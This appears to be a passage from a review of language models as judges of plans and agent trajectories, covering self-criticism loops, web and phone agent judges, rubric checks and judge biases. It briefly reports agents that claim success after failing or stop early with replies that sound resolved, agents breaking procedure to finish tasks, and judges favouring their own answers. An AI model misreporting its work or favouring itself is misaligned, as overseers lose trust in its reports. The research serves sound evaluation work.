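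This doesn't mean that the judge was nearly as accurate as VAL, because accepting an invalid plan doesn't lower the score on a problem for which the planner never finds a valid one. With disguised names, even the loop with VAL left about 63% of the problems unsolved, and on those the judge could accept any plan without affecting the score. The difference still matters to a user, because VAL shows which of the final plans are invalid, while a model that judges itself may have approved them. On Blocksworld with up to seven blocks, accepting invalid plans was by far the judge's most common mistake, and it very rarely rejected a correct one.

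The written checks were not always right either. In one sample, Gemini correctly rejected an attempt to pick up a block with another on top of it, but also wrote that the block was not on the table, where the plan had put it five steps earlier. In another, it reached the correct verdict even though its description of the state listed the same block as both clear and not clear.

### Was it the prompt, the model or the task?

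Much of the difference comes from the prompt. Bohnet and colleagues removed its elements one after another and tested each version on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. Gemini solved about 56% of them on the first attempt.

| What the judging prompt contained | Solved after ten rounds of criticism |
|---|---|
| Rules and the three steps for each action | 79.5% |
| The three steps, without the rules | 74.4% |
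| Only an instruction to verify each action | 64.0% |
| Only an instruction to verify the plan by chain of thought | 57.5% |

"Chain of thought" means that the model reasons in writing before it answers, so a general request to reason was not enough. This was apparently because the judge with the weakest prompt accepted most plans straight away, so the planner seldom had a chance to fix them. The loop used about 3.4 queries per problem with that prompt, or less than two rounds of planning and judging, compared with about 6.1 with the full prompt.

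The researchers also tried Stechly and colleagues' older judging prompts on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both prompts raised the success rate more when the problems were written in PDDL, a formal notation, than in everyday English. The prompt that asked directly for a verdict raised it from 18.5% to 19.2% in English and from 40.3% to 47.3% in PDDL. The prompt that asked for reasoning first raised it from 20.3% to 29.7% in English and from 39.2% to 65.0% in PDDL.

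Results also depend on the model. With the new prompt, GPT-4o improved from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%, but Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, did not improve on Blocksworld and improved only modestly on Logistics. Bohnet and colleagues did not test the new prompt on the 2023 version of GPT-4, so it is unclear how much of the original failure was due to the model. Results also vary by task when the model and prompt stay the same, as the weak result on harder Mini-Grid problems shows.

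Some of the gain from criticism can come from having more attempts. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, had DeepSeek V3 plan a route between two rooms on an 8×8 grid. It succeeded 44% of the time when it criticised and revised its plan over five rounds, and 45% of the time when it made five separate attempts and took the most common answer. Many of its routes still went through walls.

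The two sides disagree more about what to do with the evidence than about the evidence itself. Bohnet and colleagues argue that most interesting planning tasks have no perfect checker, so it is useful to know what a model can do alone. That is a good reason to study self-criticism, but their best prompt includes the rules in PDDL, and anyone who has those can check plans with VAL. The result without the rules, 74.4%, is more relevant to tasks that nobody has formalised, although Gemini had probably learned the rules of Blocksworld in training.

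### Keeping track of the state

Some plans are much easier to check than others for a model that has to answer immediately. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* shows that this depends on whether the model can find the current state by counting. If every effect of an action really changes something, a fact p holds at a given point exactly when

initial(p) + added(p) − deleted(p) = 1,

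where initial(p) is 1 if p held at the start and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms count the earlier actions that made p true or false. Blocksworld has this property. In the trace above, the count for "C is clear" is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 by step 3, so the robot cannot pick up C.

Counting fails when an action can be redundant. Suppose a plan adds red to an empty bag of colours twice and then removes it once. The second addition does nothing, so the bag ends up without red, but the count is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1. The judge has to find the last action that changed the fact. The theory predicts that this is much harder for transformers to learn to do on plans longer than those they were trained on.

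The researchers trained small models on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. Accuracy stayed high when every effect of an action changed something, but fell with length in the version with redundant actions. It was no better than chance on a puzzle in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or, if they are already on, off. When the researchers rewrote the rules of this puzzle with a separate action for each combination of lights, the models judged long plans almost perfectly.

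These models gave a verdict without writing anything first. A judge that writes out the state after every action only has to check the next action against the latest state, which may be why the DeepMind prompt works so well.

However, checking one action at a time does not always help. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) evaluated GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 2.0 models as agents on 40 solvable tasks. Each agent chose one action at a time, and a single impossible action ended the attempt. In one version, a second copy of the model reviewed every action before the agent could carry it out.

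The review barely affected how often impossible actions ended an attempt, which happened in 66% of attempts with it and 67% without it. The reviewing model rejected many proposals, but this mostly wasted time. The share of attempts that used up their allowance of queries rose from 0.6% to 15%, and GPT-4o's success rate fell from 40% to 35%. The reviewer saw the same history as the agent and could not query the state, so it probably shared the agent's mistaken beliefs about the state. The agents could ask for the current state at any time, but in this version they did so before only 6.7% of their actions. The researchers recommend having a validator stop impossible actions, much as Stechly and colleagues did.

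They deliberately left out reasoning models, and direct tests of the newest models as judges of plans are scarce. Among older models, GPT-4o correctly answered only 52.5% of the multiple-choice questions about plan validity in *ACPBench* (2024), its worst result on any of the seven tasks. Most of the newest evidence is about producing plans rather than judging them. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-5 solved 205 competition problems with ordinary names and 152 with disguised ones, a far smaller drop than GPT-4's. The strongest models also wrote some valid plans of more than 200 steps. A model that can do this must somehow be able to keep track of the state, so it could probably judge such plans too, but that is only an inference.

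Training can also teach a model to work through preconditions and states. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025), Llama 3 learned to do this with feedback from a validator, and its success rate at producing plans for disguised Blocksworld problems rose from 1% to 64%.

### Household plans without formal rules

A household robot's plan can be feasible but still wasteful or incomplete, and tasks like making a sandwich have no full set of written rules to check it against. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) had language models look for faults in 100 recordings of people controlling a simulated household robot. The models saw the goal and the list of actions, but had no images or simulator. They had to flag actions to remove and steps that were missing, and the researchers compared these with faults that people had marked.

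Here, recall is the share of real faults that the judge found, and precision is the share of its objections that were justified.

| Judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Simple rules | 22% | 71% |

The researchers then had a second model revise the plan after each round of objections. The paper's headline figures, "up to 90% recall and 100% precision", come from different judges. o4-mini found 90% of the faults when DeepSeek-R1 made the revisions, but only 80% of its objections were justified. DeepSeek-R1 had perfect precision but missed about a third of the faults. Gemini 2.5 had the best balance, with 89% recall and 99% precision when it also made the revisions.

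Many of the faults could be spotted with common sense, such as switching off a microwave that was never on, or picking up a remote control while cooking. The judges had more trouble with actions whose purpose depended on something much later in the plan. They failed to notice that picking up an object long before using it was inefficient, and they sometimes objected to necessary preparations. When the goal was to set the dinner table, one judge wrongly flagged the robot for picking up a plate that it had already put on the table.

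Revision took no more than three rounds for 96.5% of the plans. But it stopped when the judge found no more faults, so a fault the judge could not detect would stay in the plan regardless of the number of rounds.

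## How well do models judge what an agent has done?

In recent tests, the best judges agree with people about nine times out of ten on whether an agent succeeded, as long as the record contains the evidence needed to tell. Without that evidence, their verdicts can be useless.

In one case from Wang and colleagues, a phone agent had to add several songs to the playing queue. It chose "Add to queue" for each song and stopped. The songs were in the queue, but the agent never opened it, so no screenshot showed them. Most judges running on GPT-5-mini wrongly decided that the agent had failed.

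Trajectories are also long. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the records of coding agents averaged 49,400 tokens, about seven times the length of the research reports in the same test. Mistakes may be hard to recognise when they happen. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that many errors by computer-using agents became identifiable only several steps later.

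The definition of success also matters, because an agent can reach the right result by breaking the rules. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58% once runs that violated procedure no longer counted as successes. The two largest tests of trajectory judges, one for web agents and one for phone agents, focus on whether the agent achieved its goal.

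### Web agents

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories from web agents built on four models and tested 12 judges on most of the trajectories. The tasks ranged from shopping to updating schedules in office software. Some judges saw a screenshot of the final page, and others saw a text outline of it. The table shows some of the judges, along with the checkers that came with the tasks. Recall is the true positive rate.

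| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text outline | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text outline | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, summary of page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| The tasks' own checkers | 83.8% | 55.9% |

No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the trajectories each one accepted had failed. Lù and colleagues conclude that such judges are not yet reliable enough to measure agents or select training data.

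The precision is low partly because few of the trajectories succeeded. On the three sets of tasks with published success rates, experts counted only about 27% as successful. If that share holds for the whole test, GPT-4o must have rejected about 87% of the failed trajectories. On a set where 53% of trajectories succeed, as in the phone test below, the same judge would have a precision of about 88%.

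The checkers made the opposite mistake and rejected many successful attempts. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park", but the checker marked this wrong because it accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park".

Errors like this distort both success rates and rankings. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded 42% of the time and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33%. The checkers underestimated these rates, at 26% and 29%, while the GPT-4o judge overestimated them, at 50% and 53%. Both wrongly ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent higher.

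Judges were much worse at noticing side effects, such as buying things the user never asked for. When a GPT-4o mini judge reported a side effect, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time.

### Phone agents

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published MobileJudgeBench, a similar test for phone agents. Four agents attempted 289 tasks in 59 apps, which gave 931 trajectories. Two to four people marked each trajectory as a success or a failure, giving 492 successes and 439 failures. Wang and colleagues then made 30 judges by combining six judging methods with five models from 2025. They took five of the methods from earlier tests of agents and designed the sixth, a simple judge, themselves.

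| Method | What the judge sees | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge | Actions and up to 48 screenshots | 90.8% | 90.9% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 84.9% |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with taps marked | 90.6% | 89.8% | 84.7% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, its screen elements, summary of steps | 82.8% | 89.3% | 87.2% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
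| AndroidArena | Actions and screen contents as text | 88.2% | 87.7% | 79.0% | 84.6% | 83.9% |
| A3, sub-goals | Screenshots, checked against a list of sub-goals | 78.1% | 83.7% | 81.3% | 80.0% | 81.9% |
| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its screen elements | 76.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% | 81.5% | 78.1% |

Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. In 25 comparisons with more elaborate methods on the same model, the simple judge was significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in none. With GPT-5-mini, it used about 3,500 tokens per trajectory, while the SPA-Bench method used 21,900 for almost the same accuracy.

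A typical annotator may have been slightly more accurate than the best judge, even though two annotators agreed with each other only 88.4% of the time. The judges' accuracy is measured against the labels that the annotators settled on after discussion, and when two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them is right. If the settled labels kept every verdict that both annotators shared, a typical annotator matched them about 94% of the time.

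The simple judge running on GPT-5-mini was right 83.8% of the time when given only the last screenshot of the trajectory, and 90.8% when given up to 48. Eight evenly spaced screenshots were enough for most of that improvement, with 89.6% accuracy. Choosing the eight around informative actions, such as typing text or switching apps, was no better.

The researchers also varied the maximum number of screenshots while keeping the total number of pixels about the same. With limits of 12, 48 and 192 screenshots, GPT-5-mini scored 90.3%, 90.8% and 86.7%, and Qwen scored 86.7%, 85.7% and 82.5%. The judges probably did worse at the highest limit because the screenshots were harder to read. Only 12 of the 931 trajectories had more than 48 screenshots, so raising the limit from 48 to 192 added almost no screenshots but made each one smaller.

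Text can make up for some missing screenshots, at least for some models. With three screenshots, adding the agent's reasoning and a list of screen elements raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.3% to 90.1%, but Qwen's only from 84.0% to 84.3%.

### Judges that are too strict or too lenient

To find out why judges fail, Wang and colleagues looked at the trajectories that at least four of the five older methods got wrong with the same model. GPT-5-mini was mostly too strict, rejecting successful trajectories in 30 of its 48 cases. Qwen was far too lenient, accepting failed trajectories in 71 of its 78 cases.

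| Cause | Example or description | GPT-5-mini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rejected successes** | | | |
| Relying on the last screenshot | The agent created a folder, then moved to another screen | 12 | 1 |
| Not recognising success | The task was to start a chat, but the judges expected a sent message | 9 | 4 |
| Invisible change | Songs went into a queue that the agent never opened | 7 | 1 |
| No visible confirmation | No screenshot showed the account being switched to private | 2 | 1 |
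| **Accepted failures** | | | |
| Surface resemblance | The screen looked like the right one but was not | 8 | 17 |
| Missed constraint | The agent opened a parking lot without checking that it was the nearest | 5 | 27 |
| Partial completion | The agent wrote a note but never saved it | 5 | 27 |

Two of the five methods show the judge only the last screenshot, so the judge can hardly avoid relying on it. However, the table includes only trajectories on which at least four methods failed, so at least two of the methods that show more of the record also failed on each one.

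Judges of web agents accept incomplete work too. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent added the cereal to the cart but never bought it, and the judge wrote that the agent had "purchased" it. In another case, an agent found the travel time it was asked for but reported that the task was impossible. The judge saw the time on the screen and accepted the trajectory.

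How strict a model is also depends on the judging method. GPT-5-mini accepted 63.8% of successful trajectories when it checked a list of sub-goals, but 95.1% as the simple judge. The simple judge's instructions may help, since they explain that an agent can complete a task partway through a trajectory and that later actions don't matter unless they undo the result.

### Which judges rank agents correctly

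A judge can be wrong about many individual trajectories and still put agents in the right order. Wang and colleagues measured each agent's success rate separately on each of the six sets of tasks, which gave 24 rates to rank. They ranked these once using human verdicts and once using each judge's verdicts, then tested which measure of a judge's quality best predicted how closely the two rankings matched. Balanced accuracy predicted this well, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would be perfect), while the correlation for precision was 0.00.

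A short calculation helps to explain the difference. Suppose a judge has the same true positive rate *t* and true negative rate *u* for every agent. If an agent's real success rate is *p*, the rate estimated from the judge's verdicts is on average

q = pt + (1 − p)(1 − u) = (1 − u) + (t + u − 1)p.

The judge shrinks the difference between any two agents' success rates, multiplying it by t + u − 1. Balanced accuracy is (t + u)/2, so this factor is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The smaller the factor, the more easily chance can reverse the agents' order. Chance matters here because each success rate came from only 19 to 67 trajectories.

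For example, two judges have almost the same balanced accuracy but very different precision. The last two rows of percentages come from applying the formula to two hypothetical agents.

| | GPT-5-mini, A3 sub-goals | Qwen, SPA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| True positive rate | 63.8% | 98.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 78.9% | 79.0% |
| Estimate for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time | 23% | 58% |
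| Estimate for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time | 41% | 75% |
| Rank correlation with human verdicts | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The strict judge underestimates both agents and the lenient judge overestimates both, but the gap between the agents is about 17 percentage points with either judge. The two judges were about equally good at ranking the real agents.

The formula fails if a judge is stricter with some agents than with others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the AndroidArena method had a slightly higher balanced accuracy (79.8%) than these two judges, but its rank correlation was only 0.69, probably because its errors fell unevenly across agents. Precision still matters for other uses of the verdicts, such as training rewards, which Wang and colleagues also tested.

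Self-preference could explain uneven errors. Wang and colleagues could check for it because GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL 72B each served as both agent and judge in this test. As a judge, GPT-5-mini accepted 23.3% of its own failed trajectories but only 8.7% of the other agents'. This gap of 14.6 percentage points could reflect favouritism, or GPT-5-mini's failures could be harder to spot, so the researchers compared it with the average gap for the other four judging models. GPT-5-mini's gap was only 2.1 points larger, well within the margin of error. Qwen was harsher on its own failures than the other models were, by 8.8 points.

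The one possible exception was GPT-5-mini, whose excess leniency towards itself was 11.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 21.0) with the simple judge alone. This is weak evidence of self-preference because the estimate is based on 56 failed trajectories and is one of several comparisons.

### Checking one requirement at a time

A judge can check specific requirements, often called rubrics, instead of asking whether an agent succeeded overall. Peng and colleagues tested this with 2,458 yes-or-no questions, 1,615 about research reports and 843 about the trajectories of coding agents.

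In a simplified example, a coding agent has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. A user asks for a key, and the agent refuses, explaining that a strict rule forbids it. The judge has to check whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. It passes the agent for protecting the key, even though the agent revealed the rule when it refused.

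The best judges did about as well as individual people. Scores here are balanced accuracy, averaged over several types of requirement.

| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |

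All of these judges did worse on trajectories than on reports, and the gap was largest for the smaller models. Tool use and compliance with project rules were especially hard to judge, probably because the judge has to follow them through the whole record. Every tested model also became less accurate on trajectories, often by more than 10 percentage points, when it checked four or five requirements in one query. The effect on reports was small and mixed.

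The strongest models made mostly different mistakes. On coding trajectories, about 21% of the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped on average. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict and sometimes treated optional steps as mandatory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and Claude was strict.

Telling a judge to be stricter does not always help. On a fifth of the coding questions, a strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, a stronger open model, by 9.2 points.

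### Deliberately damaged trajectories

Researchers can avoid much of the human marking by damaging a copy of a correct trajectory and checking whether the judge accepts the original and rejects the copy. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines nine kinds of damage, such as changing a value that the agent sends to a tool, inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or repeating steps to make the record longer. One weakness is that some damage, such as removing a reasoning step, might not always make a trajectory worse.

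*BabelJudge* covers only text answers, though. Qwen2.5 7B preferred the original answer to the damaged one 82% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili, with just ten original answers per language. When the order of the two answers was swapped, its verdict on the Swahili pairs stayed the same only 48% of the time.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, applied the same idea to trajectories from a simulated customer-support desk. The agent must check that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. If it skips the check but refunds the right amount, its reply to the customer is the same as in a correct run. The test had 100 correct trajectories and 300 damaged ones, 200 of which had unchanged replies.

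A Qwen2.5 14B judge that saw only the request and the reply rejected 34% to 76% of these 200 damaged trajectories, depending on the kind of damage. It rejected the undamaged originals just as often, so it was not detecting the damage. Mohammadi therefore recommends a measure called *paired discrimination*, the share of damaged trajectories that the judge rejects minus the share of their originals that it rejects. This equals t + u − 1, so a judge that rejects everything scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. The reply-only judge scored 0 on these trajectories.

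When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it rejected all 200 flawed trajectories and none of the 100 correct ones. The instructions mattered too. In a later run, when it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its score on the flawed trajectories fell to 0.69.

Even the step-checking judge often failed to compare the reply with what the agent had done. In 50 trajectories, the only damage was one of four invented sentences in the reply, such as a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The judge caught the sentence about an apology voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 trajectories. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rejected 397 of the 400 trajectories, so its near-perfect record on the damaged ones doesn't show that it could detect damage.

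Missing evidence had a similar effect in a medical setting. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took the trajectories of agents that look up information and place orders in simulated patient records, and made 416 copies with errors such as a tenfold dose, the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory test. Six open models judged these copies with increasing amounts of evidence. The table shows the six models' average results when they were told to examine each step.

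| What the judge saw | Paired discrimination, final answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, final answer changed | Correct trajectories rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The system's responses helped most with misreported values, because without them a judge has nothing to check the reported value against. Adding the agent's reasoning made the judges worse at catching these errors. An agent's own account of its work can sway a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found this with agents that confidently reported success after failing.

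Misreported values were the hardest errors for the judges to catch, even with the full record. In 9 of 40 mistaken approvals that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge noted in its explanation that the value contradicted the patient's record but approved anyway.

Checkers and judges tended to miss different errors. The test's original checker accepted all 38 trajectories with a skipped laboratory test, while a majority vote of the judges caught 95% of them. A separate checker for individual steps caught none of the wrong medical codes, while the majority vote caught them all. But the step checker caught 70% of misreported values, compared with 35% for the majority vote. Together, the two caught 97% of all errors. However, the correct trajectories had all passed the step checker by design, so this test could not measure how often the step checker would reject correct work.

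Real errors may also be harder to catch than inserted ones. Mohammadi ran Qwen2.5 14B as the support-desk agent, and a checker found faults in 13 of 60 runs. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early. Judging step by step, the same model caught 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 early stops that Mohammadi inserted. The 7 it missed all ended with a reply that sounded as if the agent had resolved the case.

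## What biases a model's preferences?

A judge's preference can depend on things unrelated to quality, such as which answer comes first, how polished it looks or who supposedly wrote it. These matter most when the judge can hardly tell the candidates apart. Order now has little effect on the best judges in some tests, but tone and padding still sway them. Judges also tend to accept mistakes that they would make themselves.

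### Bias, noise and ignorance

*Bias* is a systematic tendency to favour a candidate for an irrelevant reason, while *noise* is variation between verdicts on the same input. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where systematic errors make a measurement invalid and random errors make it unreliable. A judge may also lack the knowledge or visual ability to tell which candidate is better. That alone doesn't favour either candidate, but the judge still has to answer, so something other than the candidates' quality determines its verdict.

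Having a model rate the same answer repeatedly shows how much its scores vary by chance. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 open models rate each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word). The most consistent models gave their most frequent score 70 to 80% of the time, and the least consistent only 40 to 50%. The scores were also coarse. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs, even though GPT-4 had preferred one of them.

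Pairwise verdicts seem steadier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts at a temperature of 1. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports figures for newer models, which were given each pair twice. The everyday questions range from code to role play. On the factual ones, both answers are meant to be correct, but one is clearer.

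| Judge | Everyday questions: same verdict twice | Accuracy | Factual questions: same verdict twice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.2% | 76% | 98.9% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 80% | 98.9% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.4% | 80% | 99.6% | 97% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 91.1% | 72% | 97.4% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 90.7% | 72% | 99.2% | 98% |

All five were steadier on the factual questions, where they also found the better answer more often.

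Because of this noise, a verdict that changes when the answers swap places doesn't prove a bias. The same study calculates an *excess*, the share of verdicts that change with the cue minus the share that change when the question is repeated. If swapping the answers changes 15 verdicts in 100 and repeating the question changes 9, the excess is 6 in 100.

Most cues mainly change verdicts that the judge is unsure of. The study also tested eight decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of text, so their confidence is easy to read. In most of the tests, cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that these models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. This fits the behavior of the PathEval judge, which could hardly distinguish the two paths and kept choosing "Path 1" after the researchers swapped them. Two cues were exceptions, since an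 emotional tone or a citation added to the better answer could flip even confident verdicts.

### Position

Showing the judge every pair of answers in both orders tests for position bias. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a *position flip* as a change in the judge's preferred answer when the two answers swap places. In an invented example, two judges each see 100 pairs in both orders.

| | Judge C | Judge D |
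|---|---|---|
| Chose the same answer both times | 80 | 80 |
| Chose whichever came first both times | 10 | 19 |
| Chose whichever came second both times | 10 | 1 |
| **Flip rate** | 20% | 20% |
| **Share of all 200 verdicts for the first answer** | 50% | 59% |

Judges C and D have equal flip rates, but only Judge D favours one position overall. Judge C's flips may be noise, or Judge C may favour the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. Repeating each pair in the same order would help to distinguish these explanations.

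Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias in 21 judges as the distance of the last row from 50%. On Zheng and colleagues' chatbot questions, the bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was also one of the most repeatable judges, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself. Repeatability doesn't measure bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

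Flips became more common on harder questions. Norman and colleagues compared 16 of the judges on the chatbot questions and on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The median flip rate rose from 9% to 17%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, flipped less often there than on the chatbot questions. These results are consistent with judges relying on position when they can't tell which answer is right.

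*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that position bias has almost disappeared from language models of 2026. Their excess was at most 6 in 100, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older judges. However, all eight decision models had a position bias, with an excess of up to 24 in 100. Two of them are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which had no such bias as an ordinary judge. The cause could be the extra training, the different form of the request, or the lack of an explanation before the verdict, but the experiment could not separate these.

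*BayesJudge* (2026), however, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had a clear bias toward the second answer. Judges compared pairs of summaries in both orders, using SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human scores. Haiku's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in only one did it choose the first both times. Yet Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 4.1 percentage points for the same model on the chatbot questions.

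A model's position bias can even change direction between tests. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it gave most of its votes to the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Results from chatbot answers may therefore not carry over to plans or trajectories.

Scoring one candidate at a time doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because the possible scores are also listed in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests whether this order matters by rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position.

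Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts cancels a constant bias towards one position, but some ways of combining the verdicts can lower accuracy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested order-swapping on LLMBar, a benchmark whose harder pairs contain a worse answer that looks attractive. Accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points because the procedure discarded correct verdicts on pairs where one answer was clearly better.

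### Length and style

Early judges often preferred longer answers. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that judges could recognise two identical answers as a tie, but that repeating material in a list could still lead them to prefer the longer answer.

By one measure, the bias toward longer answers is now tiny. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict, and the largest value for any judge was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. But Xu and colleagues ran a controlled test in which GPT-4o-mini compared answers with equal content, and it preferred the one with extra elaboration every time. It also always preferred an answer with formatting to the same answer without. In natural pairs, length varies together with content, correctness and style, so a weak correlation doesn't rule out a bias.

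A judge that prefers longer answers may be responding to their apparent substance rather than their length. Xu and colleagues conclude this about GPT-4o-mini, which penalised answers padded with obvious filler. All five of the 2026 language models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* also penalised padding, and rejected some better answers because they were padded.

Earlier tests padded only the worse answer, so a judge that dislikes padding could look unbiased or even unusually accurate. The study found the same problem with invented citations. A typical decision model chose the better answer 66% of the time when neither answer had a citation, 81% when only the worse answer had one and 41% when only the better answer had one. The rise to 81% came from a bias against citations rather than a better reading of the answers.

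Tone had the strongest effect. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone reduced a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and tone also biased the 2026 language models. Some of this effect may be sound judgement, because the better answer's main advantage was clarity, which an emotional rewrite can reduce.

Comparing judges with people helps show whether a judge's preference is a bias. In *Judging the Judges*, people preferred the version with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the five judges preferred it 73 to 97% of the time, so how readable people find the formatting explains only a small part of those judges' preference.

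### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Zheng and colleagues could not tell in 2023 whether judges favoured their own answers, because the data were limited and the differences were small. Such bias is also hard to identify because a strong model's own answer is often the better one.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with known answers to separate the two cases. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, general knowledge and programming. Among pairs with exactly one correct answer, the researchers calculated two rates:

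legitimate share = (chose its own answer, which was correct) / (chose its own answer),

harmful rate = (chose its own answer, which was wrong) / (its own answer was wrong).

On maths, Qwen2.5 72B had a legitimate share of 97% but a harmful rate of 86%. Both can be high because the model was seldom wrong when its rival was right. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 96 of 100 pairs, and it chooses itself in all 96 and in 3 of the other 4. Its legitimate share is 96 / 99, or 97%, and its harmful rate is 3 / 4, or 75%.

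Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly have good reason to prefer their own answers, but are more likely than weak models to choose their own answer when it is wrong. This doesn't show that they choose it because they wrote it. A model that got a question wrong may also judge the wrong answer to be correct, and would then choose it whoever had written it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the control that separates these explanations. They kept the question and the better answer the same, but replaced the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. If s(A, B) is the probability that the judge votes for A over B, the effect of authorship is

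s(own wrong answer, better answer) − s(another model's wrong answer, better answer).

| Judge and test | Average vote for its own wrong answer | Left after subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
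| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, an average of only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the results were still statistically significant. The amount varied a good deal. The largest Qwen model still showed an effect of about 20 points on both tests in the table, though its maths figure is based on only 20 wrong answers.

The control matters for rankings because a judge that accepts its own and other models' wrong answers equally often is unreliable but doesn't give itself an unfair advantage. The test on phone agents also found little clear favouritism.

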